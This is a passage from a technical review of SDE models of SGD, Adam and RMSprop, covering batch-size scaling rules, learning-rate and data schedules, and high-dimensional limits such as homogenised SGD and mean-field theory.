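Here σ² is the gradient noise variance along the sharpest direction, α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient, leaving out its component along the sharpest direction. For y to stay constant on average, the average of x² must be 2α/β. But the noise keeps adding to x², so each step has to shrink x slightly, which requires a negative y. Solving for small y gives a gap of

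ηβσ²/(4α).

The gap is proportional to σ², so it should be proportional to 1/B if α and β don't change.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200. In a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with B = 1,000 and 190.8 with B = 50. Across batch sizes, the gap from the full-batch value was proportional to B^−1.27. In a convolutional network, the sharpness was about 202 with full batches and 131 with B = 50.

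The direction of the effect is clear, but the formula has weaker support. The size of the gap it predicts depends heavily on how one measures α, so Liao and colleagues rescaled the prediction to match the data at B = 50 and tested only how it changes with B. The derivation also assumes a small gap, and a gap of 71 out of 202 is not small. Andreyev and Beneventano looked for a power law in their networks, over a range of architectures and learning rates, and found none, so the good fit in one fully connected network may not carry over to others.

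In the formula, the threshold stays at 2/η and the whole gap comes from noise that keeps pushing x away from 0. In Schmid and Murray's equations, variation in curvature between minibatches also lowers the threshold. The two effects can occur together and both grow as B shrinks, so measuring the sharpness at different batch sizes does not separate them.

Liao and colleagues' explanation isn't contradicted by the fact that isotropic noise fails to lower the sharpness, either. Isotropic noise with the same total variance as SGD's is spread over all the parameters, so almost none of it lies along the sharpest direction. A better test would add noise to full-batch training along that direction alone, matching the strength of SGD's noise there. Full-batch training doesn't use minibatch Hessians, so any drop in sharpness would have to come from the mechanism in the formula.

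## What does it predict when the batch size changes?

Since Σ = Σ₁/B, the diffusion term of the SDE is ((η/B)Σ₁)^½, and η and B appear nowhere else in the equation. Multiplying both by the same factor κ therefore leaves the SDE unchanged. This gives the linear scaling rule, which scales the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

With a learning rate of κη, SGD covers the same continuous time in 1/κ as many steps. Each step uses κ times as many examples, so the number of epochs stays the same. In the earlier CIFAR-10 run, going from B = 128 and η = 0.1 to B = 1,024 and η = 0.8 reduces the number of steps from about 117,000 to 14,600.

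### Where the linear rule came from

Practitioners found the rule in experiments before anyone derived it from the SDE. Malladi and colleagues credit Krizhevsky (2014) and Goyal and colleagues (2017) with the discovery. Larger batches can shorten training because it takes fewer steps and many processors can share the work of each step. Goyal and colleagues used the rule with large batches to train a network on ImageNet in one hour.

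Hoffer and colleagues had suggested in 2017 multiplying η by √κ instead, which keeps the noise covariance of one step, η²Σ₁/B, constant. But a step with a larger learning rate also covers more continuous time, so the noise per unit of time, (η²Σ₁/B)/η = ηΣ₁/B, has to stay constant. Jastrzębski and colleagues made this correction in the paper that treats η/B as a temperature.

The rule also has a simpler justification that doesn't involve the SDE. If the weights barely move during κ small steps with learning rate η, the κ minibatch gradients are nearly the same as if they had all been computed at the starting point. The κ steps together are then nearly equal to one step with learning rate κη on all the examples combined.

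### When the rule must fail

This argument fails when the weights move too far in κ steps. On the loss ½ax², for example, SGD's long-run variance is ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)), as given earlier. Multiplying both η and B by κ leaves ησ² unchanged but changes the factor 2 − ηa to 2 − κηa. With a = 1 and η = 0.1, the variance rises by 58% at κ = 8, and SGD diverges at κ = 20.

Li, Malladi and Arora derived a limit on κ from the balance 2λR = η(G + N), which they also used to show when the SDE fails for normalised networks with weight decay. As before, R, G and N are the long-run averages of the squared weight norm, the squared gradient and the noise variance. After scaling, the balance becomes 2λR′ = κη(G′ + N′). If the rule worked perfectly, R and G would stay the same and N would fall to N/κ. Both balances could then hold only if κG + N = G + N, which is impossible for κ > 1 unless the gradient is zero.

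Now allow R, G and κN′ each to differ from their ideal values by a factor of up to C. The same substitution gives κG + N ≤ C²(G + N). Li, Malladi and Arora drop the N on the left and conclude that the rule must fail once

κ > C²(1 + N/G).

With C² = 2 and N/G = 7, the limit is κ = 16. Keeping the N term gives a stricter limit of C² + (C² − 1)N/G, which is 9 here.

When N/G is large, the theorem's limit on the batch size is about C²BN/G. The product BN is the noise variance for a single example, so small-batch runs with different B should give roughly the same limit, and one such run is enough to estimate it.

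Li, Malladi and Arora tested this on several image classifiers, measuring G and N after training reached equilibrium. They set C² = 2 and counted the rule as broken when the final test error was more than 20% above the lowest they had achieved, for example above 6% if the lowest was 5%. They correctly predicted the failure of PreResNet32 at B = 1,024, described earlier. They report that across their experiments the condition was close to necessary as well as sufficient for failure.

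This is good evidence that N/G determines roughly where the rule breaks. It is weaker evidence for the value of C, which was chosen because it worked well. When N/G is large, the stricter formula with C² = 3 would make the same predictions.

### The rule can work when the SDE is wrong

Li, Malladi and Arora also give an example in which the linear rule is exact but the SDE is not. Each training example's gradient is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, whatever the weights are. Starting from 0, SGD moves left by η/B times the total count over all the training examples it has used. If η/B is fixed, grouping them into larger batches doesn't change how far SGD moves.

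The SDE predicts a Gaussian distribution for the position, with the right mean and variance but the wrong shape. After four examples, it gives a 2.3% probability to positions right of the start, which SGD can never reach. Making η and B smaller together doesn't help, even if one imagines batches of a fraction of an example, because SGD still moves in jumps of size η/B.

The success of linear scaling is only weak evidence for the SDE, because the rule requires the gradients to stay nearly constant over κ steps but doesn't require Gaussian noise.

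### The square-root rule for Adam and RMSprop

RMSprop rescales each parameter's step in the same way as Adam:

x(k+1) = x(k) − ηg(k)/(√v(k) + ε), with v(k+1) = βv(k) + (1 − β)g(k)².

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam also replaces g(k) with m, a running average of past gradients, and uses β₁ for m and β₂ for v.

Malladi and colleagues first consider a parameter whose gradient has constant mean ḡ and noise with standard deviation σ, which is proportional to 1/√B. The running average v of the squared gradient settles near ḡ² + σ². If the noise dominates, √v ≈ σ, so each step has mean −ηḡ/σ and variance about η². After k steps, the displacement has mean −kηḡ/σ and variance about kη². To keep both the same when B is multiplied by κ, η must be multiplied by √κ and k divided by κ. The natural measure of time is therefore kη² instead of kη.

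A batch four times as large halves the noise and therefore √v, which doubles the average step. Doubling η doubles the step again, so each step makes four times the progress and a quarter as many steps are enough.

If the gradient dominated instead, √v would be about |ḡ| and each step would have length η at any batch size. A quarter as many steps of twice the length would cover only half the distance. Increasing the batch size brings training closer to this regime, because it reduces the noise but not the gradient.

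The running averages cover about 1/(1 − β) steps, and since training now takes κ times fewer steps, 1 − β also has to be multiplied by κ. ε has to be divided by √κ to stay in proportion to √v.

For a general loss, Malladi and colleagues obtain this SDE for RMSprop:

dX = −P⁻¹(∇f dt + σ₀Σ₁^½ dW), du = c₂(diag Σ₁ − u)dt.

Here u = Bv, σ₀ = η/√B, c₂ = (1 − β)/η², and P is the diagonal matrix with entries σ₀√uⱼ + εη. For Adam, the noise enters through the average gradient. Apart from a correction for the first steps,

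dX = −P⁻¹m dt, dm = c₁(∇f − m)dt + σ₀c₁Σ₁^½ dW,

with c₁ = (1 − β₁)/η² and the same equation for u, using β₂. The scaling rule keeps all these constants fixed, and therefore the equations too.

"On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms" proves that the SDEs have an error of at most Cη² over T/η² steps, and that runs at batch sizes B and κB differ by at most C(1 + κ)η². For Adam, the result applies only after an initial phase, and the two runs must be in the same state when that phase ends. The theorem holds σ₀ fixed as η goes to zero, which would eventually require batches of less than one example, so it does not give the error at a practical batch size.

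If the original settings are the common η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the rule gives η = 0.002, β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.996 for κ = 4. At κ = 10, β₁ reaches 0, so Adam's m contains only the current gradient. For κ > 10 the rule would make β₁ negative, which is not a valid setting.

### Tests on images and text

Malladi and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes from 256 to 8,192. Test accuracy differed by at most 3 percentage points between the smallest and largest batches. The largest batch is κ = 32 times the smallest, so Adam's β₁ must be at least 0.969 at the smallest batch.

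In larger experiments they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and two language models, RoBERTa-large and a 12-layer GPT. Small and large batches differed by at most 1.5 points of accuracy on images and 0.5 in perplexity on text. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token.)

They also adapted SVAG to Adam and trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with steps up to eight times shorter. Accuracy, gradient norm and total noise variance stayed close to those of ordinary Adam.

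These results support the rule as an approximation over a useful range of batch sizes. A loss of three points is substantial on CIFAR-10, where a good network misclassifies about 5% of the images.

### Does the same equation mean the same training?

Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, argue that an unchanged SDE need not mean unchanged dynamics. Under the linear rule, SGD on a strongly convex loss settles at the same final loss but approaches it κ times as fast per step. They therefore prefer to measure time in units of the original η, which gives

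dX = −κ∇f dt + (κηΣ)^½ dW,

where Σ is the noise covariance at the original batch size.

This equation has the same error as the original SDE, although they also state that its error is smaller. It is the original SDE with time running κ times faster, so both predict the same distribution after every step. The objection is correct if one compares runs after equal numbers of steps, but the linear rule compares them after equal numbers of examples.

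Their objections to the square-root rule are more serious. The rule preserves the equation for RMSprop but not necessarily its starting point. The equation uses u = Bv, so when the batch size B is multiplied by κ, the same initial v gives an initial u that is κ times as large. Dividing the initial v by κ fixes this.

A harder problem is that the noise has to dominate the gradient, which they argue is mainly true near a minimum. They remove this requirement by deriving another SDE, in which v follows (∇f)² + diag Σ. In their experiments, which included a small transformer and a residual network, their equations tracked Adam and RMSprop more closely than Malladi and colleagues' equations did.

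They also propose a different scaling rule for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step. They choose it to preserve a bound on the final loss for strongly convex losses with isotropic noise. Both η and the weight decay grow by √κ, and so do 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂. The two rules compare as follows:

| Setting | Original batch | κ = 4, Malladi and colleagues | κ = 4, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues | κ = 16, Malladi and colleagues | κ = 16, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues |
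|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| β₁ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 (invalid) | 0.6 |
| β₂ | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.996 |

The bound on the final loss doesn't contain β₁ or β₂. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues choose them so that the averages keep pace with the weights, but count only the √κ speed-up from η. When noise dominates, the smaller v speeds up the weights by another √κ, so the averages would keep pace only if 1 − β were multiplied by κ, as Malladi and colleagues do. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues accept that there is no reason in principle to prefer either rule, but after testing theirs on a language model with 160 million parameters, they concluded that it might work better in practice.

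### Other ways to take the limit

The choice of equation depends on how B and β change as η goes to zero. Callisti, Romito and Triggiano (2025), in *Effective Continuous Equations for Adaptive SGD*, looked for every choice that preserves both the gradient step and the memory in v. Their heuristic derivation leaves one family, with a constant c between 0 and 1:

B ∝ η^(2c) and 1 − β ∝ η^(1+c).

Setting c = 1 gives the square-root rule. With c = 0 the batch size stays fixed, and the first-order equation for RMSprop is

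dX = −∇f/(√v + ε) dt, dv = λ((∇f)² + diag Σ − v)dt,

where λ = (1 − β)/η and the operations apply to each parameter separately. This equation keeps the squared gradient but has no random term. It also gives no rule for scaling the batch, because Σ changes with B. For any c below 1 the noise in the weights vanishes in the limit, so c = 1 is the only choice that keeps it at first order.

Callisti and colleagues also derive order-2 equations, in which v has its own random term from fluctuations in the squared gradients. If the gradient noise is symmetric, these fluctuations are uncorrelated with it, so the equation must include a second, independent Brownian motion. Their order-2 theorem for RMSprop requires an invertible Σ^½, which they acknowledge excludes networks with more parameters than examples.

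### Choosing schedules

The SDE can also help choose how to change η during training. Take the loss ½ax² with noise variance σ², and let V be the average of x². To leading order, one step changes V by −2aηV + η²σ². The best learning rate for that step is aV/σ², which reduces V by a²V²/σ². If every step uses its best rate, then after k steps V falls like σ²/(a²k) and η like 1/(ak). Early in training aV/σ² is too large to be stable, so η should start at its highest stable value and begin to decay once noise limits progress. This is a simple case of the control problem that Li, Tai and E posed in 2015.

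In *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to changes in both η and B. They study SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component and behaves somewhat like Adam. When noise dominates, the average sign is proportional to √B times the gradient, so they measure time as t = √B Σηⱼ. For a regression model with infinitely many parameters, they prove that the SDE's loss above its minimum is, up to constant factors, the initial error that remains after time t plus a sum of the noise from every step, with earlier noise weighted less.

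For the easier problems in this model, the linear rule for SGD and the square-root rule for SignSGD preserve the small-batch loss up to a critical batch size, which grows as a power of the number of training examples, D. In one test case, it grows as D^0.2 for SGD and D^0.6 for SignSGD. Ignoring constants, a million examples would allow batches of about 16 for SGD and 4,000 for SignSGD. In simulations of that case, SignSGD had the largest critical batch size, followed by Adam and then SGD.

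Wang and colleagues then trained a language model with about 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. They fitted the formula's seven constants to loss curves from two learning-rate schedules, and it accurately predicted the curve for a third. With a constant learning rate, they fitted it to the curves for batch sizes of 64 and 128 and predicted the curve for 256. This worked for both SignSGD and Adam, and the formula captured the effect of batch size better than the corresponding SGD formula.

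The result indirectly supports the √B behind the square-root rule. It covers a doubling of the batch size and does not test whether multiplying η by √κ preserves the final loss.

The data can follow a schedule too. Developers of language models often finish training on a smaller set of more valuable text, such as mathematics. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* uses an SDE for SGD on a quadratic loss to work out when to introduce this text. In this model, saving all of it for the end is best when the learning rate is constant. If the learning rate decays strongly enough, it can be better to mix some in earlier, because text saved for the end is used when the steps are small.

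More than 250 training runs, on models with 630 million and 3 billion parameters, showed the same reversal. In all 19 comparisons of decay length, the best results came from keeping the learning rate high after the valuable text was introduced and lowering it only during the last 10% to 40% of the period that included that text. The quadratic model explains why the two schedules interact, but the recommended decay lengths come from the training runs.

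## Does it hold for models with very many parameters?

The approximation theorems of Li and colleagues apply when the number of parameters d is fixed and the learning rate shrinks, and their error constant C depends on d in an unspecified way. But neural networks have very many parameters and are trained with a learning rate that is not small. Other theorems therefore cover the case where d grows and the learning rate is scaled so that the noise still has an effect.

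### How large a learning rate can be when d is large

Take linear regression with d coefficients, where each step of SGD uses one fresh example. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the targets have no noise. Let D be the squared distance from SGD's coefficients to the true ones, so that the average loss is D/2. One step multiplies the expected value of D by exactly

1 − 2η + η²(d + 2).

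The −2η term comes from the average gradient. The η² term comes almost entirely from the noise, and it grows with d because an input with d entries has a squared length of about d. SGD therefore diverges when η exceeds 2/(d + 2), whereas gradient descent on the average loss is stable up to η = 2.

If η = γ/d with γ fixed as d grows, SGD multiplies D by about e^(−2γ+γ²) over d steps, while gradient flow predicts e^(−2γ). If η shrinks faster than 1/d, the γ² term disappears and SGD follows gradient flow; if η shrinks more slowly, SGD diverges. Only the critical scaling η = γ/d lets the noise change the equation for the average loss without destroying convergence.

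The standard SDE captures this change. With d = 1,000 and γ = 1, after 1,000 steps the expected value of D falls to 0.3684 of its starting value under SGD, 0.3682 under the SDE and 0.135 under gradient flow. For fixed d, gradient flow and the SDE are both accurate to order 1. In this example, however, gradient flow's error stays the same size as d grows and η shrinks accordingly, so its constant C must grow at least in proportion to d, while the SDE's constant does not grow.

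In the earlier one-parameter model, the SDE kept the term Γ but left out a². Here Γ corresponds to d + 1 and a² to 1, so the omission hardly matters when d is large.

A large dimension also makes the loss nearly deterministic. D is a sum over d coefficients, and over d steps the random changes in D add up to only about D/√d. At d = 10,000, the loss curves of two runs differ by about 1%, even though the weights differ much more.

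In the 1990s, physicists derived equations of this kind for SGD with fresh examples. In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, Fan and Wang (2026) credit Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath with extending them to a broader class of models and to SDEs near critical points of the loss.

### Homogenised SGD

Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, study linear regression on a fixed set of n examples, which SGD draws one at a time and uses repeatedly. If the model's error on example i is rᵢ and the input is aᵢ, the noise covariance is

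Σ₁ = average of rᵢ²aᵢaᵢᵀ − ∇f∇fᵀ.

Their equation, homogenised SGD, drops the last term and replaces the average of the products by the product of the averages, which gives 2f(x)H. Without the weight penalty that they also allow, the equation is

dX = −∇f(X)dt + (2ηf(X)H)^½ dW.

This is the covariance that Mori and colleagues found near a minimum.

The replacement is accurate only if the large errors do not line up with particular directions. If one example had all the error, SGD's noise would act only along that example's input, while homogenised SGD would spread the noise over every direction with curvature. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the data and targets resemble an unstructured random matrix.

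The simplification makes the loss solvable. For large n and d it follows a deterministic curve ψ, given by a Volterra equation:

ψ(t) = f(gradient flow at time t) + η ∫₀ᵗ tr(H²e^(−2H(t−s))) ψ(s) ds.

The integral adds up the noise from every earlier time s. The strength of that noise was proportional to the loss then, and the pull towards the minimum has since reduced its effect.

Integrating the factor in front of ψ(s) over all time gives (η/2) tr H. The loss therefore grows exponentially if η tr H is above 2. If η tr H is below 2, the loss levels off at gradient flow's final loss divided by 1 − (η/2) tr H. Full-batch gradient descent is stable under the weaker condition that η times the largest eigenvalue of H is below 2. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi (2026) likewise find in *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the highest stable learning rate for least squares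 depends on the average eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrices.

Paquette and colleagues prove that the loss, and any other quadratic function of the weights, approaches the same curve under SGD and homogenised SGD. The learning rate does not have to shrink, and n and d need not be proportional, as long as each is at most a fixed power of the other. In their simulations with n = 0.9d and a learning rate of 0.8, ten runs clustered more tightly around the predicted curve as d increased.

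They also explain why the fixed-dimension theorem is of little use here. They scale the inputs to a length of about 1, so η can stay near 1. A fixed horizon T then covers T/η steps, a vanishing fraction of the n steps in an epoch, and an error bound proportional to η is not small. Scaling the inputs to length √d instead makes the learning rate small, but this does not help because C depends on the Lipschitz constants of the single-example gradients, which are then about d.

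### Poisson jumps

For nonlinear models, no SDE of this kind works in general at a fixed learning rate if SGD reuses its examples. To see why, suppose the inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, and the loss is the squared error. Each time SGD uses an example, it multiplies the error on that example by 1 − η and leaves the other errors unchanged. With many examples and B = 1, the number of times SGD uses a given example in n steps has a Poisson distribution with mean 1.

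At η = 1, a single use removes the error completely, so after one epoch's worth of steps, 63% of the errors are zero and 37% have not changed. The standard SDE replaces the count of uses with Brownian motion of the same mean and variance, which multiplies each error by e^(−1.5−Z), where Z is a standard Gaussian. The average squared error falls to 37% of its starting value under both SGD and the SDE, but 37% of the errors are still above half their original size under SGD, compared with 21% under the SDE.

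The argument that many small random steps add up to Gaussian noise can hold for each weight but fail for the model's output on a training example, because that output jumps whenever SGD uses the example.

Fan and Wang prove a general version for multi-index models, where the target depends only on a fixed number of projections of the input and on noise. The trained model has the same form. The number of examples n grows in proportion to d, the batch size grows more slowly than n, and the learning rate is proportional to the batch size.

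Their method, dynamical mean-field theory, comes from the physics of disordered magnets. It replaces the whole system with one typical weight and one typical output, each subject to the average effect of all the others, which depends partly on the past. For SGD, a Poisson process drives the typical output. The equations for the standard SDE are the same, except that Brownian motion with a drift replaces the Poisson process.

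In linear regression, the loss depends only on the mean and covariance of the driving process, so it is the same for SGD and the SDE. Fan and Wang checked this with n = 8,000, d = 10,000 and η = 0.8, for inputs of length about 1. The training loss, the norm of the weights and their overlap with the true weights agreed closely, but the share of training examples with an output between −1 and 1 did not.

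They then tried two nonlinear models at η = 3, with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. After four epochs of SGD or the SDE, they switched to gradient flow and ran it until it converged:

- With a tanh activation, SGD and the SDE separated during the four epochs, but their norms and overlaps came back together under gradient flow. They had probably been fluctuating differently around similar minima.
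- With a sine activation, the difference remained. SGD ended with a smaller norm and a larger overlap with the true weights.

The sine result is strong evidence that the shape of the noise can affect which kind of minimum training reaches, because the theory predicted the difference and it persisted after the noise stopped. But η = 3 is a severe test, since linear regression with the squared loss and inputs of length 1 would diverge at learning rates above about 2. Fan and Wang also compared learning rates of 0.5, 1.25 and 2.5 in the tanh model. The SDE was accurate at 0.5, and the gap between it and SGD widened as η increased. As η goes to zero, both SGD and the SDE approach gradient flow.

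Two further results are more favourable to the standard picture. Raising η and B by the same factor does not change Fan and Wang's limit for a given number of epochs, so the linear scaling rule is exact in that limit as long as each batch is a vanishing share of the data. In the tanh model, batches of 20 gave almost the same curves as single examples. When n is much larger than d, so that SGD rarely repeats an example, SGD and the SDE have the same limit even at a fixed learning rate. The Brownian description therefore fails because examples are reused and the model is nonlinear, not because of high dimension alone.

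### A mean-field theory of the SDE itself

In *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) independently derived the mean-field equations for the standard SDE. They expect the SDE to approximate SGD well when η/B is small, but do not claim that it matches SGD exactly. In linear regression, their equations reduce to the Volterra equation of Paquette and colleagues.

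For nonlinear models, their proof holds only up to a time proportional to (n/d)²/(η/B)², so doubling the learning rate cuts that time to a quarter. They believe this limit comes from the proof and not from the SDE. Fan and Wang's theorem, which also covers the SDE, holds up to any fixed number of epochs.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi tested their equations against SGD in logistic regression with d = 1,024, n = 2,048 and B = 10. They averaged ten runs at each of several learning rates, and the predicted training and test errors agreed well with the measured ones. So replacing Poisson jumps with Brownian motion can be harmless in a nonlinear model too, at least for classification error at moderate noise.

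### Diagonal networks at large learning rates

*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) extends homogenised SGD to the diagonal networks from the earlier discussion of sparse regression. Each SGD step uses a fresh Gaussian example with uncorrelated inputs. The paper divides the loss by d, so a fixed learning rate γ again corresponds to η = γ/d.

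They prove that, for a number of steps proportional to d, the loss and the trace of the Hessian divided by d stay within about d^(−½) of a deterministic curve under both SGD and homogenised SGD. They assume that the weights stay bounded, and verify this only for small γ in a special case. In simulations with d = 1,000, homogenised SGD followed SGD closely, even at learning rates where training diverged. At some learning rates, the loss first rose sharply while the curvature fell.

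They also report that as the learning rate γ increased, the covariance-matched SDE's error in the loss grew, while homogenised SGD stayed close to SGD. This comparison used d = 100, five nonzero coefficients, 2,000 steps and 30 runs.

That result is hard to take at face value. At a constant learning rate, the two equations are

- homogenised SGD: dX = −γb dt + γS dW
- covariance-matched SDE: dX = −b dt + √γ S dW,

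with the same b and S. Running the second equation γ times as fast turns it into the first, as García Malaxechebarría and colleagues acknowledge. If both run for the time that corresponds to the same number of SGD steps, they predict exactly the same distribution. The reported gap must therefore come from the simulations, for example from how they matched time to steps or from numerical error.

García Malaxechebarría and colleagues argue that the equations still differ as approximations, because one proof needs γ to shrink and the other needs d to grow. But a proof that covers one equation covers the other after the change of clock, so their theorem also justifies the standard SDE at a fixed γ in a nonlinear model. For correlated inputs, they propose using the full covariance of the gradient noise, which gives the standard SDE again.

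### The distance to deep networks

These theorems cover linear and logistic regression, multi-index models, diagonal networks and mixtures of Gaussian classes. Multi-index models include two-layer networks, but only if the number of hidden units stays fixed as the input dimension d grows. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi let the number of classes grow, but no faster than log d, and they require the classes' covariance matrices to have the same eigenvectors. Deep networks, by contrast, have many wide layers that train together, on data far more structured than independent or Gaussian inputs.

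The theorems also cover a fixed number of epochs or a fixed number of steps per parameter. Fan and Wang leave open what happens after that, including whether SGD typically reaches zero training loss when there are far more parameters than examples.

A network is in this regime only if the noise is also spread over many directions, which having many parameters does not guarantee. In the regression example with batch size B, the SDE keeps the term (d + 1)/B and omits the term 1. Suppose a model has millions of parameters but appreciable curvature in only 20 directions, with curvature 1 in each. At B = 128, the term that the SDE keeps is 21/128, or about 0.16. SGD becomes unstable at a learning rate of about 1.7, whereas the SDE remains stable up to about 12. The high-dimensional results therefore apply only if the many small eigenvalues of the Hessian contribute enough to tr H to outweigh the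 batch size.
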